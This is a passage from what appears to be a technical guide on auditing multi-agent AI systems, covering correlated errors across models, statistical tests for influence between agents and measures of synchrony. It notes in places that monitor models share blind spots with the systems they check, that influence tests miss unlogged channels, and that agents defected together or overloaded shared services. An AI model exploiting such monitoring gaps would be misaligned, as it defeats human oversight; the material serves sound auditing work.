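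Chen points out that if all the models are wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, no vote or selection among their answers can be right on more than 94.8%. So an auditor should count the cases that every agent fails, as well as calculating the effective number. This count will usually be small, which makes the estimated rate uncertain. Chen's count of 17 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 3% to 8%.

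People should also read these cases, because a question that every agent gets wrong may have a wrong reference answer. An audit in the estimation study flagged 5.5% of its reference answers as possible errors. Removing them changed the average shared error only slightly, so faulty reference answers weren't its main cause in that study, but they could easily account for much of a list of 17 cases.

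### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

Two agents that fail on the same case may still give different answers, and the disagreement can alert someone to the error. If they give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation. An auditor should therefore record how often two agents give the same answer when both are wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

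Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate chance agreement from other models instead. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmark families, five times each. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong.

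They then worked out how often this would happen by chance. If two models are wrong at rates p and q, independent failures would make both wrong in pq / (p + q − pq) of the cases where at least one is. Multiplying this by h, the chance that two wrong answers from the other 36 models match, gives the expected agreement. The corrected score is

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

so 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that whenever either model is wrong, both give the same wrong answer.

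For example, suppose two agents are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.01 / 0.19 = 5.3% of the cases where at least one is. If other models' wrong answers match half the time, the expected agreement is half of that, or 2.6%. If the agents actually agree in 40% of the cases where at least one is wrong, their score is (0.40 − 0.026) / (1 − 0.026), or about 0.38.

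This correction accounts for wrong answers that every model is prone to choose, but not for questions that are hard for every model. It also works best for comparing pairs. A wrong answer shared by every model in the pool does just as much damage as one shared by only two, so an auditor who wants to know how often the agents will mislead someone should keep the uncorrected rate as well.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

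Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong, even if they come from different companies and have different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion using a different measure. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, which makes accurate models look alike. It also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

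Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, AI checkers will share more blind spots with the systems they check while people rely on them more.

The two papers are not fully independent evidence, since both use data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Both also rely mostly on multiple-choice tests, where each question has only a few wrong answers.

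Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. The stronger models shared fewer failures with other models than the weaker ones did, the opposite of the pattern on multiple-choice tests. The failing programs showed that weak models often made the same simple mistakes. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow to finish, and the strongest models never made this mistake. Perhaps strong models avoid the common programming mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are more unusual, whereas on multiple-choice tests their remaining mistakes are on questions where a wrong option is very tempting. An auditor can't safely assume either pattern and has to test the models on the actual work.

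### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote of their outputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran each version on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

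In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification, five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed an initial test. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

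Most of the faulty programs failed on the same two conditions, which involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Using a different product or language did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent products, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

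Even so, Ron and colleagues argue that voting is worthwhile. Single programs failed 387 times per million inputs on average, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the first figure, and almost any vote will overrule a single bad program. Voting made much less difference among the worse programs and groups, with a 95th percentile of 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups of three. It worked badly against mistakes that two of the three programs shared.

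Nogueira and colleagues compared the gain from voting among programs with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved perfectly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the possible gain. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

Their reading of the code also shows that counts of shared failures can miss shared faults. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on its layout. Different test inputs could have made these programs fail together.

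### Choices that have no right answer

The baseline also needs to cover choices that aren't right or wrong, such as the branch name that 18 of 30 agents chose. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

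An auditor can still work out how often two agents picked at random make the same choice, even though there are no errors to correlate here. Of the 30 agents, 18 named the branch "mvp-game-loop", so the probability that two have the same branch name is at least (18/30) × (17/29), or 35%. If separate agents match 35% of the time, the same rate in a live system is not evidence of copying, even if so many matches look odd.

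Anthropic's examples don't establish this baseline, because the agents worked in shared settings. The agents that built ray tracers could talk to each other, so some may have got the idea from others. Giving the same prompt to agents with no shared forum would show how many choose a ray tracer anyway. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models.

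### Mixing models as a remedy

The most obvious way to make agents' failures less alike is to use different models. In Begin and colleagues' test, this raised the effective number of independent agents in a group of ten from about 1.4 to 2.2. In Nogueira and colleagues' test, it nearly doubled the benefit of voting. But mixing models often means including weaker ones, which can hurt performance more than the variety helps.

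Suppose a strong agent is wrong 2% of the time and two weaker ones are each wrong 20% of the time, all independently. A majority vote is wrong whenever at least two of them are, which happens 4.6% of the time, so the strong agent would do better alone. Nogueira and colleagues found that no mixture beat their strongest model, which was fully correct on 98% of problems. A vote over five programs from one pair of weak models did worse than the two models did on average. Chen also found that mixtures rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers, unless something in the question shows which model to trust.

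How the agents are combined matters as much as which models they use. If the same three agents review code and any one of them can block a change, a fault gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.08% of the time. A weak reviewer can't make this figure worse, but it can raise false alarms that someone has to deal with. Mixing models is therefore a better remedy for shared failures when any reviewer can block a change than when the agents vote.

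The provider's name is a poor guide to which models will fail differently. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. On Helm, when both models were wrong, pairs from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often, while pairs in which each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. The company mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where sharing one added about 7 points and the same difference in accuracy added about 5.

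On one set of tests, Chen found that errors correlated at 0.53 between models in the same provider's family and 0.46 between models in different families. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. The estimation study could not detect any difference between same-family and cross-family pairs. Ghanem suggests that errors correlate across families because companies train their models on much of the same public text and code. Anyone who picks a monitor from another model family for independence should therefore test the pair for correlated errors first.

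Such a test needs cases with known answers, which an organisation may not have. Tieman and Markou's method compares models without them. They collected the 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the distance between two models' responses to the same prompt by how much better they compress together than apart. Responses built in similar ways share patterns that the compression program can use. To remove the effect of length and of how often each byte appears, they repeated the measurement with the bytes in each response shuffled, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance couldn't predict.

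Model pairs that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on the benchmarks. After controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning, the mean partial correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative in all ten benchmark families, but it was weak and shrank by about half with better measures of meaning.

Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose groups of five models. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 given by groups of similar accuracy. Tieman and Markou did not test agents that use tools or work together. For now, the measure is an easy way to shortlist models, but it can't replace a test on the agents' own tasks.

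Changing the settings of a single model is cheaper than adding another, but the results are mixed. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming test, changing the prompt style made almost no difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also lowered the correlation in Begin and colleagues' test, but accuracy fell sharply at the highest setting.

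Whether extra copies of an agent help depends on why it fails. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) separate two causes of error in a mathematical model of simple classifiers. Some errors come from randomness in training, and retraining on the same data may avoid them. Others come from gaps in the training data. If the data contain no examples of a rare kind of case, every model trained on them may fail on it, and only more data will help. The theorems don't cover language models, but they suggest a practical check, which is to run the agent several times on the same case. If it fails in three runs out of ten, another copy has a good chance of catching the fault, but if it fails in all ten, another copy is very unlikely to.

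For failures that happen every time, the second check may need to be something other than a language model. Ghanem recommends conventional tools, such as programs that analyse code by fixed rules, and mathematical proofs that code meets its specification. Neither shares a language model's blind spots for the types of fault it covers. But both take the specification as given. Some of the failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment came from an ambiguity in the 1986 specification about how to measure an angle, and comparing code with the specification cannot show which reading its writers meant.

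## Testing logs for influence between agents

If two agents fail together more often in a live system than in isolated tests, one may be influencing the other, or the live system may be giving both an input that the tests left out. Logs can help an auditor distinguish these explanations because influence takes time and has a direction. If agent A influences agent B, A's earlier actions should help predict B's next actions, even after accounting for B's own earlier actions.

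### What to record

A useful log has a row for each action, showing the time, the agent, the channel, what the agent had read and what it did. In this invented extract from the code-review example, all three reviewers raise the same false alarm.

| Time | Agent | Channel | What it had read | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Reviewer A | Review comments | Draft 1 | Flagged the date check |
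| 10:05 | Reviewer B | Review comments | Draft 1, A's comment | Flagged the date check |
| 10:06 | Reviewer C | Review comments | Draft 1 | Flagged the date check |

Only the fourth column distinguishes Reviewer B, which may have copied A, from Reviewer C, which had read only the draft. C must have made the mistake on its own, unless A influenced it through a channel that the log doesn't cover.

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction with two networks. The first links each agent to the agents whose messages it has seen, and the second links it to the agents that have influenced it. Every link in the second network must also be in the first. An auditor with a complete record of what agents read can therefore skip testing whether agent A influenced agent B if nothing from A could have reached B, even through a third agent.

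### Turning text into something countable

Statistical tests need variables, so the auditor must turn each row into a category or a number. The simplest variable is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reviewer flagged the date check. *CASPIAN* (2026) describes a program for detecting attacks that spread between agents. The program turns each log entry into an event with a source, a target, a channel and some content. A message in a group chat becomes one event for every agent that can read it. The program converts text into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and also records numbers such as response times and error indicators.

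The choice of categories limits what a test can find. If the auditor records only whether each reviewer approved the change, the test can't detect that B copied A's reasoning but reached a different verdict. If a language model assigns the categories, it should label each agent's actions without seeing the other agent's. Otherwise it may label them alike because it has read both, and the test will find a dependence that the labelling created.

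### From mutual information to transfer entropy

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Write a for what agent A does at some step and b for what agent B does at the same step. Their mutual information, in bits, is

M(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of actions. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the agents were independent. If they are independent, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0 bits. If each agent runs the tests on half of all steps and they always do so together, the total is 1 bit.

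This measure is the same in both directions, so it can't show who influenced whom. Time-delayed mutual information compares A's action with B's action one step later, b′:

M(A; B′) = Σ p(a, b′) × log₂ [ p(a, b′) / (p(a) p(b′)) ].

The delayed measure is better, but it can still be high when agents merely have regular habits. Suppose two agents, A and B, each alternate between writing code and running tests, with no contact. A's action at one step exactly predicts B's action at the next, so the delayed measure is 1 bit from A to B. It is also 1 bit from B to A.

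Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed transfer entropy to deal with this problem. It measures how much A's last action improves a prediction of B's next action that already uses B's own last action:

T(A → B) = Σ p(b′, b, a) × log₂ [ p(b′ | b, a) / p(b′ | b) ].

For the two alternating agents, B's last action already predicts its next one perfectly, so both probabilities in the fraction are 1 and the transfer entropy is 0.

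Suppose A flips a fair coin at every step, and B copies the result one step later. B's past actions don't help to predict its next one, so p(b′ | b) is 1/2. A's last flip determines B's next action, so p(b′ | b, a) is 1. The base-2 logarithm of 1 / (1/2) is 1, so T(A → B) is 1 bit. B's actions don't help to predict A's next flip, so in that direction both probabilities are 1/2 and T(B → A) is 0.

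The formula here uses only one step of history. If B's behaviour repeats every five steps, one step won't capture the pattern, and the test may wrongly count part of it as influence from A. Using more steps solves this but requires a much longer log.

Transfer entropy can also be estimated without sorting messages into categories. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model to calculate how probable a speaker's next words are with and without the other speaker's earlier messages. The average gain in log probability from including those messages estimates the transfer entropy. In 300 conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, it was 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 bits in the other direction.

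A high score means that one speaker's words help to predict the other's, but it doesn't show that either speaker changed the other's mind. The score fell when persuaders told personal stories, but Goodall and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the stories failed to persuade. They tested the method on human and synthetic conversations, so nobody yet knows how well it works on agents that mostly run commands and edit files.

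### A hidden signal that looks like influence

Suppose instead that neither agent influences the other. Both follow a stream of random yes-or-no signals from outside, which reaches A immediately and B one step later. The log will look the same as when B copied A's coin flips, because B's action always matches A's previous one. T(A → B) is again 1 bit, although A has no influence on B.

If the auditor also has a record of the signal, z, they can condition on it, as Schreiber suggests for a known common cause. This means adding z to what the prediction already uses:

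T(A → B | Z) = Σ p(b′, b, a, z) × log₂ [ p(b′ | b, a, z) / p(b′ | b, z) ].

The signal already predicts B's next action perfectly, so A adds nothing and the false link disappears.

Conditioning on the signal can also remove a true link. Suppose only A receives the signal, and B copies A. A influences B, but only by relaying the signal, so the result is again 0 bits. The two systems produce identical records of A, B and the signal, so no calculation on those records can tell them apart.

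A's mistakes can sometimes show whether B is copying A or both are following the same signal. Suppose A gets the signal wrong one time in ten. If B copies A, it copies the mistakes too, so A's actions still help to predict B's after conditioning on the signal. If B follows the signal directly, A's mistakes don't show up in B's actions.

| What happens | T(A → B) | After conditioning on the signal |
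|---|---|---|
| B copies A's own coin flips | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Signal reaches A, then B | 1 bit | 0 |
| Signal reaches A, and B copies A | 1 bit | 0 |
| Signal reaches A, then B, but A errs 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Signal reaches A, which errs 10% of the time, and B copies A | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |

An auditor who suspects that agent B copied agent A should look for unusual errors that both made, such as an invented file name, because a shared source is unlikely to have produced them. A record of what B read could also settle the question if B had access to only the shared source or only A's output. But if B read both, and A relayed the source perfectly, the auditor would have to change what A says and see whether B follows.

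*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) points out that transfer entropy measures observed correlation, not direct effect. A high value is still useful for deciding which pairs of agents to investigate first.

### Surrogate data

Transfer entropy measured from a real log is almost never zero, even between agents with no link. Some of A's actions will happen to come before particular actions by B, and these coincidences raise the measured value. For two unrelated agents with two possible actions each, the expected value is about 1 / (N × ln 2) bits in a log of N steps, or 0.014 bits for 100 steps. This bias grows quickly with the number of possible actions. With ten actions each, it is still about 0.06 bits after 10,000 steps.

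Auditors need to know what the transfer entropy would be if the agents were not linked. They can estimate this from surrogate data, which are copies of the log shuffled or shifted in time to break any link between the agents. The auditor calculates transfer entropy on the real log and on, say, 200 surrogates, then counts how many surrogates score at least as high as the real log. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 201, so it can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

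The simplest surrogate shuffles A's actions into a random order, but this also removes the patterns created by A's own habits. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) warns that such careless shuffling produces too many false positives. An agent that works on one file for an hour and then on another has long runs of similar actions. The logs of two such agents will often match by chance far more closely than shuffled copies would.

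Shifting A's whole series in time keeps A's habits and breaks only its alignment with B. Actions shifted past the end of the log can wrap around to the start. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) describes a cautious version that also works on categorical data. With 99 shifts in each direction, plus the unshifted series, there are 199 values. The unshifted value must rank in the top 5 to be significant at the 5% level, whereas a plain 5% cutoff would accept the top 9.

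Shifting doesn't work well on short logs. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) notes that a log of L steps has L possible circular shifts, so the p-value can't go below 1/L, and a log of fewer than 20 steps can never reach the 5% level. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), which concerns brain recordings, notes that a slowly changing series looks almost the same after a small shift, so a short recording may offer very few shifts that really break the alignment.

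Both kinds of surrogate can fail completely if the agents' behaviour changes over the log. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) reports an experiment with simple learning programs, not language models. The programs played games for 12,000 rounds, starting almost at random and gradually becoming more consistent. The test was then run on pairs of programs from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. With ordinary shuffling, it found a link in all 2,000 pairs in one game and 1,999 of 2,000 in the other. With time shifts, the false positive rates were still 100% and 98.2%.

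This happened because each program's actions revealed roughly how far through the run it was, which helped predict how any other program would be acting at that stage. Shuffled and shifted copies lose this information, so the real log scores higher than nearly all of them. The result was the same when the programs settled down at different speeds.

Dividing the run into 32 blocks and shuffling A's actions only within each block, which kept the overall trend, worked much better. False positives fell to 5.25% and 5.50%, about what a 5% threshold should give. In a harder version of the first game, with more learning programs in each run, the rate was still 9.8%.

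A team of language-model agents that plans, then writes code, then tests it will drift in a similar way, so an auditor should shuffle within each phase. This makes real influence harder to detect when it builds up slowly. In one test of such influence, shuffling within blocks detected 43% of the links, while discarding the early part of the run detected 57.5%.

Another surrogate keeps the time of each action but shuffles identities, randomly reassigning each round's actions among the agents. If the measure falls after this shuffle, it depended on particular agents behaving consistently, which suggests stable roles. The fall doesn't show that the agents influenced each other, because agents with different prompts would keep different habits even in isolation.

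In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) applied similar ideas to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. For each comment an agent made, they compared the agent's previous 20 posts with its next 20 to see whether its writing had moved closer in meaning to the post it commented on. As a baseline, they did the same with random posts from the same day, because a news story could draw many agents towards one subject. The average change was about zero, and the results for real and random posts largely overlapped.

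Li and colleagues also found that agents did not move towards the style or subjects of their own most popular posts. When the researchers shuffled the scores among each agent's posts, the results barely changed. This is good evidence that commenting and votes had little effect on what agents usually wrote about, but much weaker evidence about influence in general, since an agent could copy a dangerous command from a post without changing its usual subjects.

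### Influence that no single pair shows

Testing agents two at a time can miss influence that depends on a combination of agents. Suppose agents A and B each approve or reject changes at random, and agent C calls a human whenever they disagree. Neither vote alone helps to predict C, because C calls a human half the time whichever way A or B votes. The transfer entropy from each of them to C is therefore 0, even though the two votes together determine what C does. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses an example with this structure to argue that networks of pairwise links can leave out important dependence.

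Information that two agents provide only in combination is synergistic. Information that either could provide alone is redundant, as when A and B always vote the same way and C copies the vote. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe how to split the information that two sources carry about a target:

information from both = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

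The information from A alone is the redundant part plus A's unique part, and likewise for B. Researchers can measure three quantities but have four unknowns, so they need an extra rule. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions. In the first voting example, each vote alone carries 0 bits, so the redundancy is 0 and the synergy is 1 bit. When A and B always agree, the redundancy is 1 bit and the synergy is 0.

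Other rules exist, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that none is best for every purpose. The number of parts to calculate also grows quickly, from 4 with two sources to 166 with four. Conditioning also complicates the analysis because it removes redundant information but adds synergistic information. In the first voting example, conditioning on B's vote raises the A-to-C transfer entropy from 0 to 1 bit.

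### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025) used these ideas in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* to test whether a group of agents was coordinating. Each of ten GPT-4.1 agents chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents exchanged no messages, weren't told the group's size and never saw one another's guesses. After each round, all ten agents received only one piece of feedback, whether their total was too high or too low.

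The task is difficult for agents that all behave alike. If the target is 127 and all ten guess 12, their total of 120 is too low, but if they all move to 13, the total of 130 is too high. Identical agents will swing between the two forever, so some have to guess differently from the rest.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first explained the game and told agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, a job and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and complement them.

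He converted each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target and sorted these distances into two categories. Then he ran three tests:

- The pair test took every pair of agents and measured how much synergistic information their current guesses carried about their next guesses.
- The whole-group test measured how well the group's current error predicted its next error, then subtracted what each agent's guess predicted separately. A positive result suggests synergy, but the test can miss it, because information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times.
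- The three-agent test measured how much three agents' guesses together revealed about the group's next error, and whether the third agent added anything to the best pair.

A separate statistical model checked whether agents differed from one another in consistent ways. The results for GPT-4.1 were as follows.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
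| Groups with significant synergy in the pair test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-group test, all groups together | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance, but weaker evidence |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next group error | No | No | Yes |
| Third agent adds to the best pair | Slightly | No | No |
| Consistent differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the differences in how the groups behaved can be attributed to the prompts. Personas made agents differ from one another in more stable ways. The instruction to think about others also tied agents' guesses more closely to the group's result. Pairs of agents accounted for nearly all of this. The success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

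The evidence for synergy is weaker. In the whole-group test, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The combined result was highly significant, so it must come from small shifts across many groups rather than a few clear cases.

The results of the pair test also depended heavily on how Riedl analysed the data. When he used three categories instead of two and removed steady trends over time, he found synergy under the first two prompts but not the third. When he instead subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that each searched for the midpoint, he found synergy only under the third prompt. He considers this second baseline stricter. An auditor should treat a result as provisional until it persists under several reasonable choices of categories and baselines.

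The paper's main text describes making surrogates by shifting each agent's guesses in time, which breaks the alignment between agents. But its appendix describes shuffling short blocks of rounds for all ten agents together. This keeps guesses from the same round aligned, so it tests whether the order of rounds matters, not specifically whether the agents are linked.

Even a clear result would not show that agents had influenced one another directly. Each guess changed the total, which determined the feedback that everyone received, so agents could influence one another through the feedback. The feedback was also a common cause of their behaviour, because all ten agents reacted to the same words at the same time. An agent that always guesses a little high because of the persona in its prompt might also seem to be complementing the others.

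Riedl found signs of synergy in other models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed at the task, and its groups kept swinging between too high and too low. All these models are now old and current agents may coordinate far better, so the experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the tests than as a measurement of what agents can do.

### Too many pairs and missing channels

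In a large system, most of the links a test reports can be false. A group of 100 agents has 100 × 99 = 9,900 directed pairs. If no agent influences another, a test with a 5% threshold will still report about 495 links. Even if 50 of the pairs have real links and the test finds them all, about nine in ten of the reported links will be false.

The auditor could lower the threshold to 0.05 / 9,900, or about 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false link below 5%. But a p-value that small requires almost 200,000 surrogates for every pair, and circular shifts would need a log of almost 200,000 steps to produce that many. Few projects will have that many steps under the same conditions.

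Testing fewer pairs is usually better, and the channel inventory and the record of what agents read can rule out many pairs before the auditor calculates anything. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019) describes a way to correct for fewer tests. For each agent, the method selects the individual sources that seem to help predict what the agent does, then tests whether those sources help together. The auditor can then correct for one joint test per agent, which with 100 agents means 100 tests instead of 9,900. At the corrected threshold of 0.0005, each joint test needs only about 2,000 surrogates.

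No correction can make up for a channel missing from the log. If one agent influences another through a shared file and the auditor has only their messages, the test may miss the influence or attribute it to an agent that happened to mention the same subject. In *CASPIAN*'s tests, with a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of normal runs, the program caught 61% of attacks using only messages and 79% when it also had records of memory, tool use and runtime behaviour.

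## Detecting agents that act at the same time

Tests for influence check whether one agent acts after another, so they can miss agents that act at the same moment. If two agents respond instantly to the same random signal, neither one's past helps predict the other's next action, and the transfer entropy between them is zero. Their timing still matters because a server or market that can handle 100 requests spread over an hour may fail if they all arrive in one second.

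### How agents fall into step

The simplest cause of agents acting at the same time is a shared schedule, such as a program that starts every agent on the hour. A less obvious cause is a retry rule, which can synchronise agents that had been running at different times. If an outage interrupts all the agents and each waits the same number of seconds before trying again, they will all retry at once.

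Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, encountered synchronised retries while testing software that moves conversations to a backup provider when the main one fails. They moved 100 conversations at once to a service that allowed 15 requests a minute. The service accepted a few and refused the rest, which retried every two seconds exactly, producing about 3,000 requests a minute, or 200 times the limit. The conversations stayed locked out, and the researchers' software eventually crashed because it ran out of network connections.

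Agents that act at the same time can fail even when there is enough capacity for all of them. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report in *HiveMind* that 3 of 11 coding agents sharing one connection to Anthropic's models failed, although the service could have handled all 11 one after another. They say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have saved all three, but they describe no test of this.

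Agents that watch the same news feed or price may act at the same time whenever it changes. Agents can also synchronise by reacting to one another's load on a shared server. If every agent sees that the server is idle and starts a large job, the server slows down. The agents then all see that it is busy and wait, and they all start again when it clears.

### The Kuramoto order parameter

Physicists measure synchrony with the Kuramoto order parameter, which treats action times as points on a circle. The auditor chooses a cycle of length T and turns each action time t into an angle, θ = 2πt/T. On an hourly cycle, an action on the hour is at 0°, one at quarter past is at 90° and one at half past is at 180°. Each angle becomes an arrow of length 1, and the order parameter is the length of the average arrow:

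r = √[(average of cos θ)² + (average of sin θ)²].

If all the agents act at the same point in the cycle, r is 1. If they are evenly spread around the cycle, the arrows cancel and r is 0.

Suppose 100 agents each act once an hour. If they all act within one minute, their angles lie within 6° of each other and r is at least 0.998. If they act at random times, the arrows don't cancel perfectly, and the average of r² is 1/N for N agents. For 100 agents, r is therefore typically about 0.1, and it exceeds 0.17 in about 5% of hours. With five agents, random timing typically gives an r of about 0.45, so the interpretation of r depends heavily on the number of agents.

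The order parameter can also be 0 when agents are tightly bunched. If half of them act on the hour and half at half past, the two groups' arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. Doubling every angle before averaging reveals these two groups, because 180° becomes 360° and their arrows line up. But three equal groups 20 minutes apart cancel whether or not the angles are doubled. An auditor should also check the peak load, which is the number of actions in the busiest minute divided by the average per minute.

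| Timing of 100 agents over an hour | r | r with doubled angles | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 3 times the average |
| All within one minute | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 60 times |
| Two equal groups, 30 minutes apart | 0 | 1 | 30 times |
| Three equal groups, 20 minutes apart | about 0 | about 0 | about 20 times |

Peak load also reveals bursts that have no regular rhythm. If agents all trade whenever news breaks, the bursts fall at different points in the hour, and r for the whole day may be low. The length of the counting window should match the timescale of the possible failure. Counts per minute would not have shown the problem with the 11 coding agents, because they needed gaps of only a few seconds.

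Shifting each agent's log in time by a different random amount produces surrogate data that show how high both measures go by chance. Neither measure distinguishes between kinds of action, so the auditor should calculate both separately for each kind, such as buying and selling.

### Overload without synchrony

A shared resource can be overloaded even if agents are not synchronised. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, where the agents' programs requested a slot 30 times a second, one run made about 20,500 requests for each accepted job. Programs that send requests this often are always active, so the order parameter could be close to 0 while the queue was overloaded. Counting requests would reveal the overload. Anthropic doesn't give the system's capacity, so it isn't clear how many more jobs an orderly queue would have accepted.

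Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had groups of four agents decide each round whether to request a unit of a resource that could supply only two. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw how many had made requests in recent rounds. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the group would have overloaded the resource in 31.25% of rounds on average.

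Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models reason alike and therefore act together, but agents can also overload a resource by requesting it too often. Four independent agents that each made a request 74% of the time would overload it in 72% of rounds. In another test, three agents with optimistic prompts overloaded a one-unit resource in 89% of rounds, although their requests were almost uncorrelated. To show synchrony, an auditor has to compare the overload rate with the rate expected from independent agents with the same request frequencies. Mori and Johnson also acknowledge that their runs differed in ways other than model size, and the models are now old.

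Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which all the agents defected at once, is a clearer case of synchrony. The rules of such a game already make players move at the same time, so the evidence of synchrony is that they all chose the same round to defect. The agents could talk to one another, so this could have come from their conversation or from the same model reasoning the same way in each agent. Repeating the game without communication would help distinguish these explanations.

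### Agents as coupled oscillators

Mitra (2025), in *Synchronization Dynamics of Heterogeneous, Collaborative Multi-Agent AI Systems*, proposed using Kuramoto's equations to predict how AI agents behave, as well as to measure their synchrony. Each agent becomes an oscillator whose angle θᵢ represents its progress on a task. The angle changes at the rate

ωᵢ + (ε/N) Σ Aᵢⱼ aⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Here ωᵢ is agent i's natural working speed, ε is communication strength, Aᵢⱼ shows whether agents i and j are connected, and aⱼ is agent j's importance or workload. The sine term speeds up an agent that is slightly behind the others and slows down one that is slightly ahead.

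Mitra simulated 10 fully connected oscillators and 81 arranged in a hierarchy, and found that stronger coupling made them synchronise better despite their different speeds. The simulations show how the equations behave, but they didn't include language models, so the connection to AI agents is still an analogy. Nobody has shown that agents adjust their pace according to the sine of the gap between them, as the oscillators do. An angle is also a poor measure of progress on a task, because it returns to its starting point after a full turn and a finished task doesn't become unstarted.

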